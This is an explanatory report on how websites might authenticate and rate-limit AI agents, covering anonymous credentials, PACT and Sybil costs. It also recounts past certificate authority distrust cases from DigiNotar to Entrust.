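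Hardware kept at home would also be harder to trust, because the report is meant to guard against a dishonest operator, and the operator would have physical access to the machine. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers with physical access to an up-to-date Intel server extracted its attestation key. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports until the chip maker revokes it. A site might reasonably trust reports from a well-guarded data centre more than reports from a home, which would put hobbyists at a disadvantage even if they bought the right machine.

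Attestation is useful when the software itself matters, for example when someone sending medical records to a service wants proof that the service's program doesn't keep copies. A hotel has less to gain from it, because the same model can book a room or copy every price on the site, depending on its instructions. If the hotel required attestation before showing its rates, it would mainly turn away people who run open-weight models at home.

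## Anonymous Bot Authentication and the cost of extra identities

A hotel doesn't need to know which model a visiting agent runs if it can limit how many pages the agent requests. But limits and bans work only if the agent's operator can't easily come back under new identities. Free credentials make that easy, which is the main objection to them.

John Douceur of Microsoft Research named this attack in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. He argued that a system can't prevent it under realistic conditions without a central authority to vouch for identities. Even if participants test whether each identity has its own resources, such as computing power, someone with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants.

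The figures for Moltbook, about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million agents, come from the security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone at the end of January 2026. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, each owner had 88 agents on average, and the site set no limit on registrations, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. The 17,000 are accounts, and one person may have held several. A typical owner may also have had far fewer than 88 agents, since a few scripts could have registered most of the total.

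### What a million requests cost

Suppose a site allows each identity r requests, and a new identity costs c. Someone who wants to make V requests needs V/r identities and pays cV/r. If the limit is 1,000 requests per identity, a million requests take 1,000 identities. If each identity is a $10 domain, the total is $10,000, or one cent per request. If the site counts free subdomains as separate identities, the extra identities cost nothing, and lowering the limit doesn't make the requests more expensive.

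The site could apply one limit to everything under a registered domain, as Let's Encrypt does with certificates. But then everyone with a subdomain from the same free host would share an allowance, and a single scraper could use it up before the hobbyist's agent arrived.

One cent per request is also too high an estimate for a patient attacker, because a domain lasts a year and works at every site. If an identity costs c and can make r requests a day at each of S sites for D days, each request costs c/(rSD). A $10 domain that makes 1,000 requests a day at each of 100 sites for a year makes 36.5 million requests, at about 27 cents per million.

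Bans raise the cost again. If sites recognised the scraper and all banned its domain after 5,000 requests, a million requests would cost $2,000. So the price of a domain may matter less than how quickly sites notice abuse and whether they warn each other.

Low limits hurt scrapers far more than hobbyists. The hobbyist may need only 20 requests to find a room. If the hotel's site allowed each domain 20 requests a day, the hobbyist would still need only one $10 domain, but a scraper making a million requests in a day would need 50,000 domains, which would cost $500,000. A company that sends all its customers' requests under one domain couldn't work within that limit, but it can usually negotiate a higher one.

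### From registration to an anonymous request

Rescorla and Barnes designed a way for sites to enforce limits without learning whose agent is visiting. Rescorla presented it to the Web Bot Auth working group on 13 April 2026, according to the agenda in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth WG Virtual Interim* (2026).

The hobbyist first registers with an attester, an organisation that checks whether applicants meet its published policy. Rescorla and Barnes mention three possible requirements: being a registered corporation, holding a domain name or holding a block of IP addresses. Suppose the attester asks for a domain, and the hobbyist proves that he controls agent.example. The attester gives his agent a signed attestation that it can use at any number of sites.

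If the agent showed this file to every site, the sites could compare records and track it. Instead, it sends each site a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid attestation from this attester. The site can check the proof without seeing the attestation or learning anything else from it.

The agent could repeat the proof to get a fresh allowance, so each proof includes a nullifier, a value that depends on the attestation, the site's domain name and the current time window. If the agent tries twice at hotel.example in the same window, both proofs contain the same nullifier and the site rejects the second. At another site the nullifier is different, so two hotels can't use it to match their visitors.

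The site then issues its own credential to the agent, with a limit of, say, 1,000 requests, and the agent uses it to authenticate each request. The site can tell that a request is within the limit, but not which agent sent it or whether two requests came from the same one. It can link requests over the limit. Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, so the agent makes one only to obtain the credential, which takes much less computation to use.

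The April draft builds on Privacy Pass, a protocol that engineers developed in 2018 so that users of the anonymous browser Tor would see fewer Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. A user proves something to an issuer, for example by solving a CAPTCHA, and receives tokens that websites can verify but can't trace back to the user (Mozilla, 2026).

One version uses a blind signature. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number, with all arithmetic done modulo N. The user's software picks a random token with hash h and a random number b, and sends the issuer h·bᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns hᵈ·b. The software divides by b, which leaves hᵈ, a valid signature on the token. The issuer has never seen h or hᵈ, so it can't recognise the token when the user spends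 it.

Anonymity doesn't change how to calculate the cost of extra identities. The cost c is now the money or effort an attester requires, and Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can get several credentials if registration is cheap and the standards are low. One of their example policies requires a payment of $100. At 1,000 requests per attestation, a million requests would then cost $100,000, but the hobbyist would have to pay $100 before looking up a room.

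### What sites would give up

This gives the hobbyist clearly more privacy than Web Bot Auth, which shows the same address to every site. It could also reduce the advantage of a famous name. If his agent and ChatGPT's used the same attester, the hotel couldn't use their credentials to tell them apart or favour one. His home IP address might still identify him, though, and a large company could set up an attester only for its own agents.

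In return, the hotel gives up the ability to allowlist or blocklist individual agents, audit what one agent did, or build up a record of its behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes leave it to attesters to assess agents and inform sites. If scrapers with the hobbyist's attester cause trouble, the hotel can lower the limit for everyone who uses that attester or stop accepting it. Either response would also hurt the hobbyist.

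The draft describes these losses as intentional, because the aim is to limit the harm from bots without making it trivial to discriminate against particular ones. But anonymity makes some abuse harder to spot, such as credential stuffing, in which a bot tries stolen passwords on many accounts. Two operators who visit different sites could also pool their credentials to exceed their limits.

Rescorla and Barnes compare attesters to the certificate authorities (CAs) of the Web PKI. Millions of websites rely on a much smaller number of CAs, and sites could rely on a few independent attesters in the same way. Several attesters could follow the same policy, as CAs follow common requirements, so that operators could choose among them. An agent would then need only a few credentials to visit most sites. A free attester that automatically checked control of a domain would be close to a Let's Encrypt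 for agents.

The comparison is weaker for the sites that accept the credentials. Browser makers choose CAs for all their users, but each site would have to choose its own attesters or, as with agent registries, leave the choice to its delivery network. The draft allows a large network to act as its own attester. Such a network could refuse to register the hobbyist, but to exclude him from only some of its customers' sites, it would have to set up separate issuers for them.

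### Letting any website vouch for its users

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. PACT is meant to let websites that already know a person vouch for that person to other sites. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* (2026) gives the example of a VPN service, which hides its customers' IP addresses by sending their traffic through its own servers. Many sites block all VPN traffic because some of it is abusive. If the VPN service vouched for each subscriber, a site could limit each one individually and let most of them in.

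In PACT, websites called anchors vouch for people by giving their browsers tokens called endorsements. Any site with suitable information, such as records of paying subscribers or long-standing accounts, can be an anchor. A moderator, which may be the site someone is visiting or a service that many sites share, accepts an endorsement and issues a credential in return. The moderator learns only that the endorsement came from one of the anchors it trusts, not which one.

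The credential contains a hidden balance. On each visit, the browser proves that the balance is high enough, and the moderator returns an updated credential with more or less credit. The moderator can raise a well-behaved visitor's balance without learning the balance or the visitor's identity. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* explains that an issuer can revoke such a credential by refusing to refund the token that the user has just spent.

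This restores some of what sites lose under the April version of Anonymous Bot Authentication. A hobbyist's agent that behaves well could earn more access without a name. In July, Rescorla and Barnes revised their draft to use the same architecture and renamed their attesters "anchors". They still warn that the design hasn't had significant security analysis, and they note that an unsolved problem with the nullifier might prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

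PACT could help the hobbyist more than a free certificate would. According to Mozilla, an agent can carry its user's credentials, and the user is responsible for what it does. A hobbyist with an account at a participating site wouldn't need a domain, a key directory or a place on Cloudflare's list, and it wouldn't matter which model he ran. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) add in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* that a site can't tell from the credential alone whether a person or an agent is using it. But the site can still turn the agent away for other reasons.

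An agent's operator could instead become an anchor and vouch for its own agents. This would suit a large AI company better than a hobbyist. Sites could also require agents to use different anchors from people, in which case a hobbyist's ordinary accounts might not help.

Hiding the anchor also makes moderators wary of weak ones. A moderator has to give every newcomer the same starting balance, because a higher balance for some would reveal which anchor they had used. Mozilla says that in practice this means the balance that suits the moderator's weakest anchor. An attacker will use the cheapest anchor, so if the accepted anchors' endorsements cost c₁, c₂ and so on, the c in the calculation becomes the smallest of them. Adding a free anchor for hobbyists can lower that figure but not raise it, so a moderator that worries about scrapers has a good reason to leave it out.

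Mozilla recognises the danger that sites will trust only a few established anchors, which would then become gatekeepers. It suggests measuring how much abuse comes through each anchor without identifying individual visitors. Each browser would send encrypted information about the anchor it had used, and several servers would together compute the totals. A new anchor could then show that its users behaved well. But someone would first have to persuade a site to accept the anchor for a while without any data.

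The remaining way to protect a limit is to ration endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues note that endorsements are valuable only if they are scarce, so an anchor has to restrict how many it gives each user. Rescorla and Barnes' July draft also describes single-use endorsements, which require an agent to get a new one for every moderator. The anchor could then cap an agent's use across the whole web, and attackers would save much less by reusing an identity. Such a cap would be awkward for a crawler that visits millions of sites but would barely affect someone comparing rooms at five hotels.

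This work is at an early stage. In late August 2026, the architecture was still an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted, according to its listing (Schlesinger and colleagues).

### Why Mozilla rejects device attestation

Hardware is scarce too, and two earlier systems relied on it. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which it abandoned in 2023, would have let a site ask for proof of a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Mozilla objects that users would have lost control both to the attester, which would have decided which devices and operating systems to approve, and to each site, which could then have decided which browsers to admit. If many sites had kept lists of approved browsers, a new browser would have had almost no way to gain access to them. The same would be true of a hobbyist's homemade agent.

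Apple's Private Access Tokens, which are built on Privacy Pass, have been in use since 2022. An Apple device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens and can spend them at websites without letting the sites link its visits. Mozilla approves of this part of the design and says the tokens have shown that rate limits are effective. It objects that a device can get tokens only if the manufacturer has ultimate control over it. If many sites required the tokens, people would need expensive hardware from one of a few companies to use the web.

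Apple also can't simply let other organisations vouch for users. According to Mozilla, the tokens protect privacy only if the party that checks the device and the party that issues the token don't collude. It is reasonable to assume they won't when Apple chooses both, but that assumption would be risky in an open system where anyone could take either role.

Mozilla has an interest here because it makes a browser but doesn't control a major operating system. The argument still applies directly to the hobbyist, whose home computer may run Linux on parts from several manufacturers.

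Critics of PACT doubt that it can avoid the same outcome. The blog rud.is (2026) argues that attackers will farm tokens, which moves the abuse to the sites that issue them, and that hardware attestation is the way to stop this. Someone could easily open thousands of accounts at a lenient anchor, wait until they qualified for endorsements, and sell them to scrapers. The anchor could respond by demanding phone numbers, payments or approved devices. If most anchors chose devices, PACT would end up with the rules Mozilla wants to avoid.

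According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of an April Cloudflare post, Cloudflare accepts that anyone must be able to build their own device, browser or operating system and still use the web. By that standard, the design fails if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works. The published design doesn't prevent this, because each moderator chooses its own anchors.

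### Whom each kind of scarcity excludes

To prevent Sybil attacks, an issuer has to require something that attackers can't get cheaply in bulk, and some honest people won't have it either. The amounts below assume that an attacker needs 1,000 identities, and the $100 deposit is only an illustration.

| What the issuer asks for | Cost to an attacker | Cost to the hobbyist | Who has trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
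| A domain name | About $10,000 a year | About $10 a year | People who can't pay online or manage a domain |
| A refundable $100 deposit | $100,000 set aside, and lost if the issuer finds abuse | $100 set aside | People without savings |
| A $100 fee | $100,000 | $100 | Most people who use an agent occasionally |
| An existing account | The price of 1,000 accounts | Nothing, if he has one | Newcomers, and people who avoid or have lost accounts |
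| Proof of personhood | The price of 1,000 people's cooperation | A check of his documents or body | People without documents, or who refuse the check |

Domains are probably the best of these for someone who can already run an open-weight model. But $10 a year is also a modest cost for a commercial scraper, especially if it can use each domain at hundreds of sites.

A deposit is better for honest operators than a fee, because they get the money back. But someone has to decide when an operator has forfeited it, and an issuer that profited from forfeits would have a reason to be harsh. Deposits also work poorly with anonymous credentials, because if the hotel can't tell which agent misbehaved, it can't report the operator who should lose the deposit.

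Charging for each request avoids the Sybil problem. At a price of p per request, V requests cost pV however many identities the operator uses, so there is no gain from splitting them up. At one cent each, the hobbyist's 20 requests cost 20 cents and a scraper's million cost $10,000. Collecting the money is difficult, since processing a 20-cent card payment may cost more than 20 cents. Researchers and archivists who copy many pages for the public would also have to pay the same rate as commercial scrapers.

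Existing accounts are the most convenient option for anyone who has them. Mozilla counts email addresses and phone numbers as naturally scarce, and says that even maintaining a free account takes some effort. But the large platforms have the most accounts, so hobbyists would depend on those platforms, much as Sigstore's users depend on their login providers. Mozilla would let people without endorsements solve a CAPTCHA or log in instead, as they do today. This may do little to stop attackers, because Mozilla says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people.

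Proof of personhood aims to give each person only one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. An issuer might check a passport, meet the applicant in person, or scan part of the body, as the company behind the World network does with irises. In principle, this is the strictest limit on extra identities, because money alone can't create more people. But an attacker can pay people to lend him their credentials, and poor people would have the most reason to accept. These checks would also exclude people who lack papers, live far from a scanner, or don't want to give a company their biometric data.

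Cloudflare describes PACT partly in these terms, saying that sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" will issue tokens that prove a human is in the loop. Mozilla's design proves less, since a VPN subscription shows only that somebody paid for it. The weaker claim is better for the hobbyist, because his agent may well search for rooms while he is asleep.

A site could accept several kinds of proof, so that someone without a phone number could use a domain instead. This would exclude fewer people, but attackers would choose whichever proof was cheapest.

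## Certificate authorities that lost trust, from DigiNotar to Entrust

A browser accepts a certificate for any website from any CA in its root store, so someone who wants to impersonate Google can break into any of those CAs, not just the one Google uses. Attackers can choose among issuers of agent credentials in the same way. Browser makers can distrust a CA they judge careless or dishonest, which protects their users but hurts website owners who chose that CA in good faith. Whoever kept a list of trusted issuers for agents would eventually face the same decision about whether to remove one.

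### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites, government services and legally binding signatures. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report for the Dutch government, describes how an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The CA servers had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder had reached them by 1 July by tunnelling through other machines, and created the first false certificate on 10 July.

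The intruder took control of all eight CA servers. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same machines, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out misuse. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and considered the list incomplete.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, when staff repaired a daily check that compared its certificates with its office records. By 27 July it had found and revoked 332 certificates in three batches, according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*. About 200 others that Fox-IT later listed were apparently still valid, including one that covered every address under google.com. DigiNotar thought it had contained the problem and did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this delay first among the failings.

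From 4 August, attackers used the Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran. They probably planted false entries in the DNS servers of Iranian internet providers, so that browsers trying to reach Google connected to the attackers' machines. Most browsers accepted the certificate without showing a warning. During the attack, browsers at 298,140 IP addresses checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, and 95% of those addresses were in Iran. The number of victims is uncertain, because people share addresses and some browsers didn't run the check. Anyone who captured a victim's Gmail login could read the stored messages and then reset the victim's passwords on other services.

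The attack came to light because Google had built a list of its own sites' genuine keys into Chrome. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum that Chrome was blocking the site. If the attackers had impersonated a site whose keys were not on the list, the interception might have lasted much longer.

Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its root store within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year, Mozilla had blocked false certificates from Comodo, a much larger CA, but kept Comodo in its store because the company had contained the problem and reported it immediately.

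Readers argued about DigiNotar's removal in the comments under Mozilla's announcement. One complained that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and wanted an outside body to decide, since DigiNotar's customers had done nothing wrong. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its root store, and that the false certificates endangered many more people than the removal would harm. That is a good reason to act quickly in an emergency, but not a reason to deny a CA an independent appeal afterwards, though DigiNotar would have been unlikely to win one. Veditz also noted that DigiNotar charged about a thousand euros for a certificate, so its poor security can't be blamed on low prices.

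The removal hit the Dutch government hardest. DigiNotar issued government certificates through a separate system, and officials at first told Mozilla that the intruder hadn't reached it. Mozilla exempted those certificates, then withdrew the exemption when the government changed its assessment. According to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011), most of the government's sites nearly went offline, and officials asked Microsoft to delay a Windows security update by a week. Nico van Eijk, a law professor, points out in SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013) that the delay let people keep dealing with the government under certificates that might be compromised.

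On 3 September a director acting for the Dutch state took charge of DigiNotar's operations. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. Notaries and bailiffs who depended on its signature certificates challenged the regulator's decision to end the company's registration, but lost. Van der Meulen (2013) argues in *DigiNotar* that the problem became a disaster partly because nobody had an effective plan for such a failure.

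### WoSign and StartCom, 2016

WoSign, a Chinese CA, and StartCom, an Israeli one, both gave away certificates, and StartCom did so before Let's Encrypt. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a public list of the faults that came to light in 2016, includes serious errors in how WoSign checked domains for its free service.

For several months in 2015, WoSign let applicants choose which port the check used. A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens for connections, and an ordinary user of a shared machine can usually open the high-numbered ones. A researcher obtained a certificate for a university's domain this way. WoSign counted 72 certificates issued after such checks, but it later admitted that it hadn't recorded the ports directly, so the count may be too low.

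Another WoSign bug let an applicant who had proved control of one domain add any other domains to the order before submitting it. A man who controlled only his own page on GitHub's hosting service got a certificate for github.com. WoSign's staff noticed the next day, because GitHub was on their list of important names, and revoked the certificate. But they treated it as an oddity and didn't look for other false certificates. The bug lasted another two months, and it and a related bug produced 33 false certificates.

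A free issuer of agent credentials could easily make errors like these, since it too would rely on automated checks. But browser makers usually forgive a bug if the CA reports and fixes it, and they stopped trusting WoSign mainly because it deceived them.

The deception concerned SHA-1, an ageing hash function that CAs had agreed to stop using for new certificates at the end of 2015. Browsers enforced this by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate dated 2016 or later, but a CA writes the date itself, so it could evade the check by backdating. Mozilla found about 67 certificates that WoSign seemed to have issued in January 2016 and dated December 2015. Three contained timestamps from public logs that proved the backdating. Sixty-two of the certificates were dated Sunday 20 December, although WoSign's staff normally issued this kind only on working days. WoSign blamed a software bug for some and described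 47 others as normal orders.

WoSign had also bought StartCom without telling Mozilla, whose rules required it to disclose the change of ownership. A lawyer who read the Israeli company records confirmed that the purchase was complete on 1 November 2015. In 2016 WoSign first said the deal wasn't finished, then announced an "equity investment" in a company it fully owned. It claimed the two firms operated independently, although WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's only director. An investigator had also obtained certificates signed by WoSign by changing one number in a request to StartCom's automated service.

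After a public debate that began in August, Mozilla (2016) announced on 24 October that Firefox would reject certificates either company issued after 21 October. It also blocked the backdated certificates it had identified and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, which had missed many of the faults. Google (2016) took similar steps after concluding that WoSign had knowingly broken the rules and that both companies' managers had tried to mislead browser makers. WoSign had many customers in China, but a proposal that Gervase Markham (2016) of Mozilla posted for discussion rejected the idea that Firefox users there needed less trustworthy CAs.

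The cut-off relied on the dates in the certificates, which WoSign had a record of falsifying, so Mozilla warned that it would remove both companies' roots immediately if it caught either backdating again. Existing customers could keep their certificates for the time being, and those who wanted another free one could go to Let's Encrypt. StartCom stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018.

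### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec was much harder to remove. It owned well-known brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, according to a Google figure quoted by SANS Internet Storm Center.

In September of that year, it emerged that Symantec had issued about 2,600 certificates that nobody had requested, some of them for google.com, according to *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018). Symantec fired the employees who had issued the google.com certificates. Google let Symantec remain a trusted authority in Chrome on condition that it published all its new certificates in public logs.

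Boing Boing (2017) reports that an independent researcher found another 108 improper certificates in January 2017. Google's investigation started with 127 suspect certificates, but by March Google put the number at 30,000 or more, issued over several years. Redmond Magazine (2017) reports that Symantec admitted improperly issuing 127 certificates but disputed the figure of 30,000.

Symantec counted only the certificates that someone had shown to be wrong, whereas Google also included those whose checks nobody could rely on. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems, and Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec didn't supervise them properly and had known for some time about their security weaknesses. Google's number is the better measure of the risk, because a browser can't tell which of the 30,000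 certificates are sound. But it isn't the number of false certificates, and headlines that treated it that way were unfair to Symantec.

The browser makers then negotiated with Symantec for months. In July 2017, Markham (2017) asked Mozilla's community whether Firefox should act sooner than the dates Google had proposed. He warned that this would make Firefox the first browser in which websites stopped working, and said Mozilla would accept Google's dates unless it decided otherwise by the end of the month. A browser that acts alone against a large CA may lose users who blame it for the broken sites, which limits how independently root stores can act in practice.

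Under the final plan, Symantec had until 1 December 2017 to move its certificate business to another company's systems. In April 2018, Chrome would stop accepting certificates Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would stop accepting all the others from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold the business to its competitor DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert, instead of rebuilding its own systems.

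Symantec's removal took 21 months from the first public report, and customers had to replace their certificates even if nothing was wrong with them. Some had to do it twice, because a replacement from Symantec's old systems lasted only until October 2018. Mozilla postponed its last step that October because more than 1% of the million most popular websites were still using the old certificates.

### TrustCor, 2022

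TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, lost browsers' trust although nobody had found a false certificate. On 8 November 2022, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary posted findings from his research with Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, to Mozilla's public policy list. Corporate records linked TrustCor to Measurement Systems, a firm whose code had secretly collected data from users of popular Android apps. The two companies had shared officers, and a test version of TrustCor's encrypted email app contained the same code. The *Washington Post* reported further links to a company that had sold interception equipment to the US government.

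TrustCor denied wrongdoing and answered questions on the list for about three weeks. Mozilla found the answers unconvincing and announced on 30 November that Firefox would reject TrustCor certificates issued after that day. Microsoft set an earlier date. Existing certificates kept working in Firefox until they expired, and TrustCor had few customers, so the decision caused little disruption.

Distrusting TrustCor was probably the right decision. A CA with ties to a surveillance business could do enormous damage with one false certificate, and few people would miss TrustCor. But a company can hardly disprove a suspicion about its associates, and a standard based on associations is vague enough for a biased judge to abuse. An AI company that decided which agent issuers to trust could fairly easily find undesirable associations in a rival's issuer.

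### Entrust and the cases since

Entrust was a long-established CA with many large customers. In March 2024 it discovered that more than 26,000 of its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required link to its policies. The missing link put no website's visitors at risk, but industry rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Entrust argued against revoking them and for a while continued to issue certificates with the same flaw. In May, Mozilla published a list of Entrust's recent incidents and asked the company to explain how it would improve.

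Google didn't find the explanation good enough. On 27 June it announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates because years of incident reports had "eroded confidence in [Entrust's] competence, reliability, and integrity", according to *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024). In *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) wrote for Chrome's root program that the decision was firm, but that Entrust might regain trust by demonstrating genuine change.

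The first cut-off date was 31 October. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024), which also invites Entrust's customers to switch to Sectigo, reports that Google later moved the date to 11 November. Certificates from before the cut-off stayed valid until they expired, so customers could move at their next renewal. Entrust began reselling another CA's certificates and in 2025 sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

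Critics could reasonably call this a heavy punishment for paperwork errors. The best argument for it is that browsers depend on CAs to revoke certificates quickly when something is wrong with them. If a CA can't or won't do this for a harmless fault, nobody should expect it to do so after a break-in like DigiNotar's.

Google gave similar reasons when it announced on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would drop Chunghwa Telecom, a large Taiwanese telephone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year and says that a CA must bring Chrome's users more value than risk. CyberInsider's *Google to Drop Trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates in Chrome* says the change applied to certificates with log timestamps after 31 July, which gave customers two months to find another CA. Unmitigated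 Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes the news as yet another case of a CA that hadn't learned from others' failures.

The grounds for distrust widened between DigiNotar and Netlock. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar after criminals used its certificates, and WoSign after it lied. By 2024 they could drop a CA for responding badly to its own minor mistakes. This probably makes the web safer, because browser makers can act before anyone gets hurt. It also gives them more discretion, since whether a company has shown enough improvement is a matter of opinion.

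Browser makers also remove roots for routine reasons. On 1 July 2026, Chrome dropped three of DigiCert's roots because it now requires CAs to keep website certificates separate from other kinds, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). Certificates issued from those roots before that day remain valid until they expire. Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, according to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

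A milder case involves the same separation rule. On 10 July, Chrome's root program told the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional that some of its intermediate certificates broke the rule, according to the public bug report *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026). The CA filed a preliminary incident report, which anyone can read and comment on, and promised an update in September. Nothing in that report suggests that Google plans to distrust the company.

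### Let's Encrypt's 2020 bug

Let's Encrypt has also missed a revocation deadline, on a far larger scale than Entrust, but it remained trusted. Domain owners can publish a DNS record called a CAA record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domains. A CA has to check this record no more than eight hours before issuing a certificate. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found that its software sometimes failed to do this. If an order contained ten names that needed a fresh check, the software checked one name ten times and skipped the other nine.

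The bug dated from July 2019 and affected 3,048,289 certificates, or 2.6% of Let's Encrypt's active certificates. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing within minutes of confirming the bug and deployed a fix about two hours later. The danger was small, because every applicant had proved control of the domain in the previous 30 days. A certificate could be improper only if the domain's owner had since published a record barring Let's Encrypt from issuing it.

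The rules still gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke all three million. It published the list and emailed the customers whose addresses it had. By the deadline, owners had replaced about 1.7 million certificates, which Let's Encrypt revoked. It also revoked 445 certificates for domains whose records now forbade it to issue them, since these were most likely to be improper. It did not revoke the remaining 1.3 million or so, explaining that doing so would break many websites and worry their visitors. They would all expire within 90 days anyway.

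No browser maker distrusted Let's Encrypt for this. It had disclosed the problem at once and dealt with the riskiest certificates first, and the short lifetimes of its certificates limited the harm from the rest. Entrust's certificates lasted up to about 13 months, and its missed deadlines were part of a pattern. Those differences seem large enough to justify the different outcomes. But Let's Encrypt also had advantages that an unknown authority would lack. Millions of small websites relied on it, and Mozilla, which runs one of the root stores, had helped found it.

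Automation made the response faster but didn't solve the problem. ACME clients could get a new certificate in seconds, but most renewed on a schedule, and the ACME extension that lets an issuer tell them to renew early didn't exist yet. An issuer of agent credentials would need a similar mechanism from the start, because a hobbyist may not read an email from the issuer for a week.

### How public logs changed detection

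In 2011 outsiders couldn't see which certificates DigiNotar had issued, and the company itself didn't know. The breach became public because one browser could check the keys of one website. By 2016 researchers could search public logs for certificates from any CA that used the logs. These logs provided the proof that WoSign had backdated certificates. After Symantec's first scandal, Google made the company log its certificates so that outsiders could monitor what it issued.

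Logs have also made it easier to distrust a CA. In 2016 browser makers had to rely on the dates WoSign wrote in its own certificates. For Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, Chrome used timestamps signed by independent logs, so a CA can't extend its deadline by backdating certificates. Browsers can then keep accepting existing customers' certificates without giving a dishonest CA a way to issue new ones they would trust.

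People discovered TrustCor's associations and WoSign's purchase of StartCom by reading company records and comparing software, not from certificate logs. Entrust's refusals to revoke certificates were visible because CAs have to explain their mistakes in public bug reports. A similar system for agents would therefore need public incident reports and disclosure of ownership as well as logs. Logging also poses a privacy risk to hobbyists that it doesn't pose to companies, because a public list of every agent credential could reveal which individuals run agents.

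### Were some authorities too big to remove?

In April 2011, a few months before DigiNotar fell, The Register (2011) compared the largest CAs to banks that the US government had called "too big to fail". It argued that browser makers couldn't remove these CAs without disrupting huge parts of the internet. This claim can be checked against the later cases.

| CA | Notice before browsers rejected new certificates | When existing certificates stopped working |
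|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | None | Within days, except for some government certificates |
| WoSign and StartCom | None | In stages, during 2017 in Chrome |
| Symantec | About eight months | April or October 2018 in Chrome |
| TrustCor | None | On expiry in Firefox |
| Entrust | About four and a half months | On expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Two months | On expiry |

Taken literally, the claim is false. Symantec had issued almost a third of all valid certificates, yet browsers stopped accepting all those from its old systems. But its size gave it more time. Symantec received the longest notice, helped negotiate the terms, and sold the business while it was still worth a great deal, whereas DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

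The seriousness of each case also mattered, so size doesn't explain all of the difference. Attackers were using DigiNotar's certificates to spy on people, and any delay would have helped them. WoSign had many more customers than TrustCor but got no more notice, presumably because browser makers no longer believed what it told them. Comodo reported a break-in at once and survived, while DigiNotar hid one the same year and did not survive. Comodo's survival fits the theory about size better than any other case, but the difference in disclosure can explain the outcomes without it.

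Let's Encrypt would be the hardest CA to distrust, because most websites now use its certificates. Other CAs offer free certificates through ACME, so in principle a site owner could switch by changing a few settings. But hundreds of millions of sites would have to switch within one certificate lifetime, and the other CAs would have to handle the demand. In 2020, owners replaced only a little over half of three million certificates in the time they had. Browser makers could probably remove Let's Encrypt over a year or two, but they would have no good options if an intruder took control of it tomorrow.

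A free issuer for hobbyists' agents would be in a much weaker position than Let's Encrypt or Symantec. A delivery network that stopped accepting its credentials would lose almost nothing, and the site owners who pay the network might not notice. The hobbyists would have to rely on rules that guaranteed them notice and a hearing, or hold credentials from a second issuer in case the first was no longer accepted.

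## The CA/Browser Forum and the browsers' root programs

When a browser maker distrusts a CA, it usually cites a rule that the CA broke. Many of these rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group in which CAs and browser makers vote on how CAs should issue certificates. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also run root programs, which choose the CAs their software trusts, and each can add rules without a Forum vote. An issuer of agent credentials would need rules too, and the Forum is the closest precedent for writing them.

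### Who has a vote

The Forum's main product is the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for website certificates. Among other things, they set how a CA may check that an applicant controls a domain, how long a certificate may last and how quickly a CA must revoke a faulty one.

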